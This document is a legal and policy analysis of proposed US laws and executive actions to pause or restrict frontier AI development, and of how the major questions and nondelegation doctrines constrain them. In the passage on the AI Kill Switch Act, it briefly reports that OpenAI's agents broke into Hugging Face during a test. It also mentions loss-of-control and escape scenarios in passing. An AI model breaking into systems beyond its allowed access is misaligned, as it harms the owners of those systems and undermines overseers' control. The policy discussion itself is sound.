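
These bills also differ in who can change their scope. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the department would adjust the computing threshold every year, so officials could extend the pause to smaller models or narrow it without a vote. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let officials only raise its thresholds, so they could exempt developers but not add any.

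### Powers to stop a particular model

Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, developers could work without prior approval, but the government could intervene when a system became dangerous. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the Secretary found that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and that falls into certain categories, including weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of control.

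The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes narrow limits on these powers. Work continues unless the Secretary acts. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, so the two together could stop a model for 135 days. Renewal requires a new finding, so a stop lasting years would need one roughly every three months. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger passes.

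Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order. An affirmative safety standard instead requires the developer to show that its model is safe. For many frontier models, there is no good evidence of either safety or danger. Their developers would have to stop under an affirmative standard but could carry on under the FRONTIER Act.

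The bill's broader safety test would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside evaluators, who would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But a poor assessment would not itself stop the model. The evaluator would refer the case to the Secretary only if the risk was imminent, and would have 72 hours to do so. A danger that grows slowly, or becomes clear only after the model has helped to build its successor, may never count as imminent.

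Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The original would have barred states from adding certain obligations, but the revision would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills they compare.

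The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The department could act only after an incident, and the system would keep running unless the department intervened.

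Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which rules out newly released models. These limits make the bill easier for companies to accept, but they exclude the period before release, when developers first find out what a model can do.

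### Export controls and requests in June and July 2026

While Congress was drafting these bills, the executive branch restricted frontier models without a new law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal analyst Charlie Bullock dates the change in the administration's thinking to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before that, he writes, the administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. A December 2025 executive order, for example, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

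At first the administration responded to the new risks with voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 included measures on national security but ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. About ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it later lifted. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

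An export control restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries, and American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Such a control does not bar a company from training a model or selling it to Americans. But AI developers serve customers around the world over the internet and employ many foreign researchers, and a company that can't reliably separate permitted users from prohibited ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone. The law exempts most export control decisions from public notice and comment, so the government can act in days.

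Critics describe the episode as licensing that Congress never enacted. If a company needs officials to agree before it can sell a model widely, it needs a licence in practice, even though the order disclaims one. Hashim and colleagues similarly say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. By that account, companies already needed approval before release in December, though there was no published standard and they had no right to an answer.

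The administration's account relies on the distinction in its order between general licensing, which it rejects, and measures against particular threats to national security. The distinction has some merit, since a licensing system covers every qualifying model, while an export control can apply to one model and be lifted when the concern ends. OpenAI also limited its release at the government's request, not under a prohibition. But a request may be hard to refuse when the government making it has just restricted a competitor's products. The strongest evidence for the administration's account would be a case in which a company declined such a request and released its model without penalty.

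No legislature voted on the controls or the request, so neither was a legislated pause. Neither was an affirmative safety standard, because no published rule specified what evidence from Anthropic or OpenAI would be enough. Officials could act and back down faster than under any of the bills. Meanwhile, a developer with a new model had no written rule it could use to work out whether it could sell the model.

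Two proposals would limit this kind of discretion. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping it from a foreign rival, so the clause would not necessarily rule out another export control. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress goes further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it. The draft would protect the public from arbitrary restrictions, but it would also protect developers, including Anthropic, from a government that wanted to act early on incomplete evidence.

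In early December the White House's SI Force, a body for overseeing superintelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Status in December 2026

Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Sanders intends to do so, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before that Congress ends.

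Democrats will control both chambers in January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if they all vote for a bill, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on it. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that an override would be hard without weakening the bill. The need for Republican votes favours narrow measures with sponsors from both parties, such as the Kill Switch Act, over a general pause.

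The table compares each measure with an open pause and a safety standard. Several are neither, because they let work continue until the government finds a reason to stop it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | If officials do nothing | Place between the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium (S. 4214) | In Senate committee | Construction stays stopped | Legislated pause on construction, which only Congress can end |
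| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | In committee in both chambers | Ban stays in force | Open legislative ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | In committee in both chambers | Training stays stopped | Conditional moratorium, followed by a safety standard |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Depends on the final text | Safety regulation that could become a pause if the regulator can cap capabilities |
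| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Release waits, unless the law provides otherwise | Safety standard, and a de facto halt to releases if nobody can pass |
| American AI Security Act | Not enacted | Release can go ahead after the deadline | Safety review that cannot halt releases through delay |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Not enacted | Testing does not begin | Mandatory testing without a required level of safety |
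| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committee, with a revision under way | Work continues | Neither: temporary orders, with the burden of proof on the government |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee | Systems keep running | Neither: shutdown orders after an incident |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed | Releases go ahead | Neither: rules out mandatory licensing |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Lifted | Releases go ahead | Neither: executive restriction without a new statute or a published safety test |
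| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI complied in mid-2026 | Releases go ahead | Neither: informal government request |

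## Finding authority for an agency to halt development: the major questions doctrine

Congress has enacted none of these bills, so an agency that wanted to halt frontier AI development now would have to rely on an existing statute. If Congress passes a safety law, the agency will still have to show that the law authorizes a halt. Either way, developers would probably sue and invoke the major questions doctrine, the rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance.

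The major questions doctrine governs how courts interpret statutes, not whether statutes are constitutional, so an agency that loses under it can ask Congress for clearer authority. If a law itself forbids training, officials don't need to rely on an implied power that someone could dispute. The doctrine therefore threatens a de facto halt, imposed through a safety standard no one can meet, far more than a legislated pause.

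### How a court applies the doctrine

A court begins with the ordinary meaning of the statute. If the words do not cover what the agency has done, the agency loses, and the court does not need the major questions doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh points out in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, that the doctrine matters only when the agency would otherwise win. This happens when the statute's words are broad enough to include the power but do not mention it.

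The court also has to decide whether the power is major, and no ruling sets a threshold. Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested looking for great political significance, an effect on a significant part of the economy, or billions of dollars in private spending, according to Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023). A halt to frontier AI would probably meet all three tests.

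If the power is major, the agency must point to clear authorization. Congress does not have to use particular words. Gorsuch accepts, for example, that a power to "tax imported goods" would have authorized the tariffs as well as the word "tariff" would. Kavanaugh lists four considerations that help a court decide whether broad wording is clear enough, and Gorsuch uses much the same list:

- whether the agency claims to have found a large new power in an old statute
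- how earlier officials understood the statute
- whether the power fits the agency's mission and expertise
- whether the wording is indirect or tucked into a minor provision

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it harder for agencies to defend their readings of statutes on smaller questions too. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

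*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which predates the tariff case, illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above one horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better definition itself, unless Congress had expressly told the department to define the term.

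Suppose a law barred the training of "unsafe" frontier models without defining "unsafe". Before 2024, an agency could have set the limit at a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe and asked the courts to defer to its reading of the law. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, and when an agency claims a major power, courts applying the major questions doctrine resolve doubts about its authority in the challenger's favor. The agency would now want a clause directing it to set the limit.

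### What the Court has refused and allowed

| Case | Words the government relied on | Power it claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Authority over "drugs", meaning articles intended to affect the body | Regulate tobacco | Refused |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations necessary to prevent the spread of disease | Ban evictions in most of the country | Refused |
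| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers | Refused |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | Health and safety requirements for healthcare facilities | Require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers | Allowed |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation away from coal | Refused |
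| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency | Cancel $430 billion of debt | Refused |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Power to "regulate" importation in an emergency | Impose tariffs on nearly all imports | Refused |

*Brown & Williamson* bears most directly on a de facto halt. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes to young people, but left them on sale to adults. It reasoned that nicotine is a drug because it affects the body. But the FDA's statute allowed only products that were safe for their intended use, and the agency had itself found cigarettes deadly. Five of the nine justices concluded that if the statute covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, each time assuming that tobacco would stay on the market. The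 majority therefore held that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes. The dissenters thought the statute left the agency free to choose a milder remedy.

An affirmative safety standard that nobody can meet has the same structure, because the agency would have to refuse everyone. A developer could cite this consequence to argue for a narrow reading of the statute before the agency had refused any applications. The agency would reply that Congress has not passed comparable laws protecting frontier training, and that a model that lacks proof of safety today is different from an inherently deadly product. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA express power over tobacco but barred it from banning cigarettes outright, so legislators know how to let an agency regulate a product without letting it ban the product.

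In *West Virginia*, the EPA had set emission limits so strict that no existing coal plant could comply just by running more cleanly. Owners would have had to generate less power from coal, or pay for gas, wind or solar power instead. The Court held that the EPA could require plants to run more cleanly but could not decide how much coal the country should burn. It also doubted that the agency could order existing plants to shut down. The major questions doctrine does not prevent Congress from setting a standard that industry cannot meet, as it did when it wrote the 1975 car emission limits into the Clean Air Act.

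In the pandemic cases, the Court gave considerable weight to whether the agency was doing its usual kind of work. The Centers for Disease Control had tried to regulate landlords. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) normally dealt with dangers particular to workplaces, and in its half century it had never adopted a broad public health rule like the vaccine mandate. The same day the Court blocked OSHA's mandate, it allowed the health department's, partly because healthcare workers were used to vaccination requirements. Four justices dissented from that decision, so the result was uncertain even when the rule closely matched the agency's ordinary work.

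### The tariff decision

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The rates started at 10% and at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

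On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. In support, Justice Elena Kagan noted that the key provision combines nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction, making 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides regulating imports raises revenue.

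Only three justices, Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, so that part of the opinion is not a holding of the Court. They wrote that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years, and that other statutes grant tariff powers explicitly and limit them strictly. They also rejected an emergency exception to the doctrine. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary. Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that IEEPA authorized tariffs clearly enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

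The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. That may be true for foreign affairs, but it offers little help to a domestic AI agency. Kavanaugh's dissent, joined by Thomas and Alito, strongly endorses the doctrine for domestic regulation. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that makes six justices who would expect the agency to show clear statutory authority, though they disagree about how clear it must be.

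### Why the justices disagree

Gorsuch sees the doctrine as protecting the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress. He compares officials to agents acting for a principal, and argues that courts have long required express words before an agent could use an extraordinary power. One of his examples is Cahaba, Alabama, whose charter expressly allowed it to license liquor. The town set the price of a licence at $1,000 and jailed a man who would not pay the fine for selling without one. A court freed him in 1857 because the price amounted to a ban, and the power to license did not include the power to prohibit. Developers could make the same argument against a safety standard that no applicant can meet.

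Gorsuch also worries that if a court wrongly reads a doubtful statute as granting a power, Congress may be unable to take it back, because that requires a new law, which the President can veto. Kavanaugh replies that Congress has other means of control, especially its power over funding.

Barrett sees the doctrine as part of ordinary reading. Her best-known example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, she has probably exceeded her instructions, even though the children had fun. Context could change that, for example if the parent had left park tickets on the counter. Gorsuch objects that the word "fun" plainly covers the trip, and that the trip seems wrong only because we already expect agents to get clear permission for something so unusual. Barrett replies that readers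 naturally take such expectations into account, including those drawn from the Constitution.

The difference could matter to whoever drafts the statute. Gorsuch would look for words that specifically grant the power to halt development. Barrett might accept less direct evidence, such as a section on how developers should store half-trained models during a halt. Congress would have little reason to write such a section unless it expected a halt.

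Kagan would read the statute in context, with some common sense about how Congress usually delegates, and would not require Congress to be especially clear. In *West Virginia* she argued that Congress writes broadly because it cannot foresee every new problem, and that the majority had overridden Congress's choice. Gorsuch accuses her of reading statutes broadly for agencies and narrowly for President Trump. She answers that statutes differ and that her method does not always favour the executive. Her approach would be the most favourable to an AI agency with a broad mandate, but the tariff case shows that the agency could still lose.

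Many critics call the doctrine unpredictable. Two former Federal Communications Commission officials, writing for Brookings, supported a new digital regulator but said "nobody knows" whether its main decisions would survive. The Court reserves the doctrine for extraordinary cases, but in the officials' experience, every company about to lose considers its case extraordinary. The law firm Venable (2026) lists the meaning of "vast economic and political significance" among the open questions. Law professors Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman have argued that opponents can even narrow a statute by stirring up controversy about a rule made under it. According to Lawfare, the implications of the tariff decision will take years to understand.

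The tariff opinions support the complaint. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh apply the same four considerations to the same statute and disagree about three of them.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that Congress may avoid the uncertainty by writing plainly, but a plainly written AI bill would probably get fewer votes. The two former officials worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and recall that its ambiguities were essential to getting it passed. Some members would support a strict AI safety standard only if they could deny having voted for a ban, and the vagueness that wins them over would weaken the agency in court.

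### Existing statutes

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President give priority to defence orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials could argue that data centers are facilities, and that keeping them from dangerous training runs promotes national defence. A challenger would answer that Congress passed the act to get things produced, and that judges are suspicious of new uses for old laws, such as using this one to stop production. Congress has also limited when the President can use the allocation power to control civilian markets. In 2023 President Biden relied on the act to make AI developers report on their models, a much smaller power.

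The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a better basis for restricting a particular model, because it expressly covers transfers of technology and serves national security. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models show how disruptive such a restriction can be. The act also exempts export decisions from most ordinary court review, so a challenger might have to show that officials had gone completely outside their powers. A challenger could plausibly show this if officials used the act to forbid training altogether, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps it there has exported nothing.

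IEEPA has stronger wording than either, since it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The tariff decision may help the government here. The majority described blocking and prohibiting as the statute's purpose, and objected to tariffs because they raise revenue, which a halt would not do. But IEEPA applies only if the transaction involves property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the emergency arises largely outside the United States. A developer with foreign investors might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet if the danger is that an American company will lose control of its own system. IEEPA also exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Developers would argue that the exemption covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

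The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The commission could argue that releasing a dangerous model fits this definition. Training one fits much less well because consumers are not yet involved. Preventing a global catastrophe is also far from the commission's usual work. The commission would have a stronger case against a developer that lied about its safety testing. Brookings warns that a judge might object even to the commission enforcing the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023.

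These statutes could support restrictions on particular models, exports or claims, but none is a secure basis for a general halt. The government could avoid most of the problem by using its purchasing power. The former officials suggest that public bodies buy AI only from companies that meet a set of standards, and courts would have difficulty objecting. This would put pressure on developers but would not stop one that could manage without government contracts.

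### A new mandate to ensure safety

Suppose Congress creates an AI safety agency and tells it to "ensure that frontier AI systems are developed safely". The agency then requires proof that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, and nobody can provide it.

The agency would be in a much better position than OSHA was, because its statute would be new and specific to frontier AI, and its whole job would be judging the safety of models. It could argue that safety regulators ordinarily refuse to approve unproven systems, and that Congress knew from years of testimony how little developers could prove. The healthcare vaccine decision would also help, because the Court accepted a major measure under a general power to protect health and safety.

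Developers would reply that OSHA also relied on the word "safe". They would argue that a power to ensure that companies develop AI safely implies that development will continue, just as the EPA's power to make coal plants cleaner implied that the plants would keep running. They could also cite failed bills, because courts are more sceptical when an agency claims a power that Congress has repeatedly declined to grant. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act fails and Congress passes a general safety mandate instead, developers will say that Congress considered a halt and chose regulation. The agency can answer that bills fail for many reasons, and that Congress can reject a permanent ban on superintelligence without rejecting a demanding burden of proof.

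Under current case law, developers would probably win a challenge to a standard that stopped all of them indefinitely. The agency's chances would improve considerably if at least one developer could meet the standard, or if the agency could show a realistic way to meet it, because the rule would then look like regulating an industry rather than closing it. A general mandate is therefore least reliable when an agency uses it to impose a halt.

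### An express power to forbid training

Congress could instead write that the agency "may prohibit the training of frontier models, including by refusing every application, until a developer shows that its system meets the standard". This would satisfy even Gorsuch's version of the doctrine. Developers could still argue that Congress had handed over too much of its lawmaking power, but that objection concerns the Constitution, not the statute's meaning.

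Challengers would then argue that a halt exceeds the power the statute grants. A power like the FRONTIER Act's, to suspend "a model" that poses an imminent danger, does not clearly allow an agency to stop a whole industry because safety is unproven. The SAFE AI Act's reported power to limit growth in capabilities would come closer, but a court might ask whether a limit on growth can be zero. A power over training may not cover the fine-tuning or internal use of an existing model.

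A court might also reject an agency's definition of the systems it regulates. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that requires a Commerce Department office to define frontier models and update the definition regularly. The office sets a threshold based on computing power. Ten years later, a new kind of system reaches the frontier with very little computing power, and the office adds a test based on capabilities. Although the law expressly lets the office update the definition, a sceptical court might find that Congress had not clearly authorized a larger licensing system with less objective criteria. Congress could reduce this risk by including capabilities among the permitted criteria in the original statute.

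A safety standard loses much of its political appeal if the statute expressly allows the agency to refuse everyone, because opponents can then call it a power to ban AI and supporters cannot honestly deny it. But under the major questions doctrine, courts are more likely to uphold the agency's authority if legislators admit in the statute that the standard may amount to a halt. The agency would still decide whether to impose one.

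### Refusing one licence at a time

An agency might try to avoid the doctrine by refusing each application separately, for reasons specific to that developer, and never announcing a general rule. The leading cases all concern nationwide rules or programmes, and every licensing law allows for some refusals. If each refusal raised a major question, regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors could hardly function.

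*Brown & Williamson* makes this strategy riskier than it looks. The FDA's rules were fairly modest, but the Court considered the ban that would follow from the power the agency claimed. Developers would ask a court to consider the standard behind a single refusal in the same way. A refusal based on errors in a model's tests would probably not raise a major question. But if the agency refused a model because no known method can establish that any frontier model is safe, the same reason would rule out every other applicant, and a court could reasonably treat the refusal as an industry-wide rule, even if it was the agency's first.

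### Halts on national security grounds

Kavanaugh would exempt foreign affairs and national security from the doctrine, because Congress usually means to give the President wide discretion in those areas. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone in peacetime, but left open whether it applies to other powers. Gorsuch would apply the doctrine with less force where the President has his own constitutional authority, for example as commander in chief.

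An order to keep a model's weights away from a hostile military fits all of these positions fairly well, but only the broadest version of Kavanaugh's would cover an order to stop an American company from training in the United States in case its system escapes control. The government would argue that such an escape could threaten the whole world. Gorsuch anticipates this kind of argument, noting that climate change and the pandemic were also global threats and that the Court applied the doctrine in cases about both.

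If the justices in the tariff case kept to their positions, a President who stopped training under a foreign affairs statute might well avoid the requirement of especially clear authorization from Congress. The three dissenters would not apply that requirement to foreign affairs statutes, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not apply it at all. But the ordinary meaning of the statute would still have to support the order, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson concluded that it did not support the tariffs. A law about exports or foreign property would be a poor fit for a purely domestic training run, however serious the danger.

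## Writing the statute: delegation limits and the constitutional risks of a direct pause

A statute that expressly let an agency forbid training would make Congress's intention clear, but developers could still argue that Congress may not delegate that power. Article I of the Constitution assigns "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand them to anyone else. Developers can use the doctrine against a statute that leaves an agency to decide what is safe, but not against one that itself bans training above a stated amount of computation, because Congress made that rule.

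Challengers who argued that a pause statute delegated too much power would probably lose. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate power as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan counted only two cases in which a law failed this test, both in 1935. In one, Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without saying when he should do so. A bill providing only that an agency "may prohibit the training of frontier models" would have the same flaw. In the other, Congress had let the President turn industry codes into binding law, and a group of New York poultry butchers had written the code in question. A bill that gave legal force to developers' own safety frameworks would invite the same challenge.

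### How much guidance is enough

The Benzene case of 1980 is the closest precedent for a regulator that demands proof of safety. Congress had told OSHA to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that nobody had shown any level of exposure to a carcinogen to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. According to *The New Nondelegation*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, there was little evidence at the time that one part per million posed a serious medical risk.

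In the benzene case, four justices, the largest group in the majority, concluded that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. They warned that a broader reading might make the statute an unconstitutional delegation. As a rough guide, they wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but that one in a billion clearly was not. The proposed AI limit of 1 in 100,000 falls between these figures, but a catastrophe could kill far more than one person, so a much smaller probability could still be significant.

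This reading put the burden of proof on the agency. If a court read "safe" the same way in an AI statute, the regulator would have to prove danger before any developer had to prove safety. A drafter who wants developers to carry the burden must write that into the statute. Justice William Rehnquist would have gone further and struck down part of the OSHA statute, because Congress had avoided deciding how to balance workers' lives against the cost to industry.

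The Court allowed a broader delegation in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court had objected that some pollutants have no known safe level, so any limit above zero accepts some harm, and the EPA had no principle for deciding how much. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the delegation, holding that Congress did not have to specify how much harm was too much.

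Under *Whitman*, an AI agency also could not save an unconstitutional delegation by adopting strict criteria of its own, because the guidance has to come from Congress. The Court also held that the EPA could not consider costs in setting air quality standards, because the statute did not clearly allow it. An AI bill should therefore specify whether the regulator may approve a somewhat riskier model if it is expected to bring large medical benefits.

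In *Gundy*, Congress had created a national register of sex offenders but left the Attorney General to "specify the applicability" of the law to about half a million people convicted before it passed. Kagan and three colleagues read the whole statute as requiring him to register these people as soon as feasible. That reading gave him only temporary power to deal with practical problems, so the delegation was easily valid. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but offered to reconsider the test in a later case.

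The Supreme Court upheld the test when such a case reached it, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telephone companies must pay into it. Kagan, now writing for six justices, said that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and must give more guidance when the agency's actions affect the whole economy. The statute met this test because it required contributions "sufficient" to support defined services, which set both a minimum and a maximum on what the FCC could collect.

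The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on the contributions. Kagan replied that a number can be worthless as a constraint. For example, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would leave the agency free to do almost anything, while a tight standard in words could restrain it far more.

The ruling also helps bills that rely on outside evaluators. A private company prepares the financial forecasts for the telephone fund, and the challengers argued that the FCC had given the company government power. The Supreme Court disagreed because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. An AI agency could likewise use private auditors if it could still reject their conclusions.

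### Gorsuch's stricter test

Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks the intelligible principle test has come to permit almost anything. Under his dissent in *Gundy*, Congress could delegate in three situations. It could set the policy and leave an agency to "fill up the details", such as the design of tax stamps for margarine packages. It could write a rule whose operation depends on a fact the executive must find. It could also give the President discretion over matters the Constitution already places partly in his hands, such as foreign affairs.

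His examples of laws that depend on facts include a trade embargo. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France each tried to stop American trade with the other. Congress provided that if the President found that one of them had stopped interfering, an embargo would apply to the other. The Court upheld the law in 1813. Later in the century, Congress made the Brooklyn Bridge lawful only if the Secretary of War found that it would not obstruct ships on the East River. In both cases Congress chose the rule and its consequences, and an official checked whether the condition was met.

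Gorsuch would ask whether the executive only has to find facts, whether the statute sets out those facts and the criteria for judging them, and whether Congress made the policy decisions. He cites with cautious approval a 1991 case in which the Attorney General could temporarily ban a dangerous drug to avoid an imminent hazard, but first had to consider its history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk have a similar structure.

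Chief Justice John Roberts joined Gorsuch's dissent in 2019 but Kagan's opinion in 2025, when only Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas sided with Gorsuch. Congress doesn't currently need to satisfy Gorsuch's test, but a pause might last for years, and the Court's membership could change in that time. If Congress has already agreed on the policy, writing a statute that passes both that test and the current one takes little extra effort.

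The choice of agency may matter too. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh worries about independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. He suggests either letting the President dismiss those heads or applying a stricter test to the agencies' powers, which might include sending proposed rules to Congress for approval. The Commerce Department would avoid this objection because the President can dismiss its Secretary at will.

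### Three draft clauses

Suppose Congress is considering three ways to write a halt:

- "No one may train a frontier model unless the agency finds that it is safe."
- "No one may train a frontier model unless its developer shows that the annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000."
- "No one may train a model with more than 10^26 operations until the agency finds that the facts listed below are true."

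A statute requiring only that AI be "safe" would probably survive the current delegation test, since the Court upheld the Clean Air Act despite how little guidance it provided. But the Court expects more guidance when a decision has large economic effects, and it can save a doubtful statute by reading it narrowly, as four justices did in the benzene case. The law would then remain in force but no longer halt frontier AI. The requirement would fail Justice Gorsuch's test because it would let an official decide how much risk the country should accept.

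A numerical risk limit answers that objection, since Congress itself chooses the acceptable risk, and it would very likely pass the current test. But the agency would still choose what evidence to accept, which could decide whether any model meets the limit. Gorsuch wants standards precise enough for Congress, courts and the public to tell whether an agency has followed them. To satisfy him, the statute would have to define a catastrophe and specify acceptable methods for estimating its probability.

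If Congress told the agency to choose the risk limit, the clause would probably pass the current test, because the EPA chooses limits for air pollution. Gorsuch would likely object that choosing the limit is the main policy decision.

A pause that ends when stated facts are true fits both tests best, because Congress imposes the ban and sets the terms for lifting it. But an official must be able to check those facts. For instance, Congress could require three independent teams each to correctly classify at least 95 of 100 models as deceptive or honest in a blind test. A finding that "adequate safety methods exist" would not work as well, since the agency would have to decide what is adequate. However, under the more exact condition, the ban would end even if researchers passed the test with a method that does not work on a new kind of model.

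The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lasts until a new department has staff and rules. Both conditions are easy to check, but meeting them does not establish that AI is safe. The statute would need a separate intelligible principle to guide the department's later decisions.

Congress could also tie the pause to other countries' conduct, for example by ending it if the President found that China had resumed large training runs. The embargo of the Napoleonic Wars is a direct precedent. Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both allow broader delegation in foreign affairs, so this may be the safest condition to leave to the President.

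### Who checks the agency's finding

Members of Congress who vote for a conditional pause may fear that a later administration will declare the conditions met when they are not. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the statute cannot guard against this by letting either the House or the Senate cancel the finding by a vote.

Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause extreme hardship. The statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. The Court held that a vote that changes the rights of people outside Congress is lawmaking, so the measure must pass both chambers and go to the President to sign or veto.

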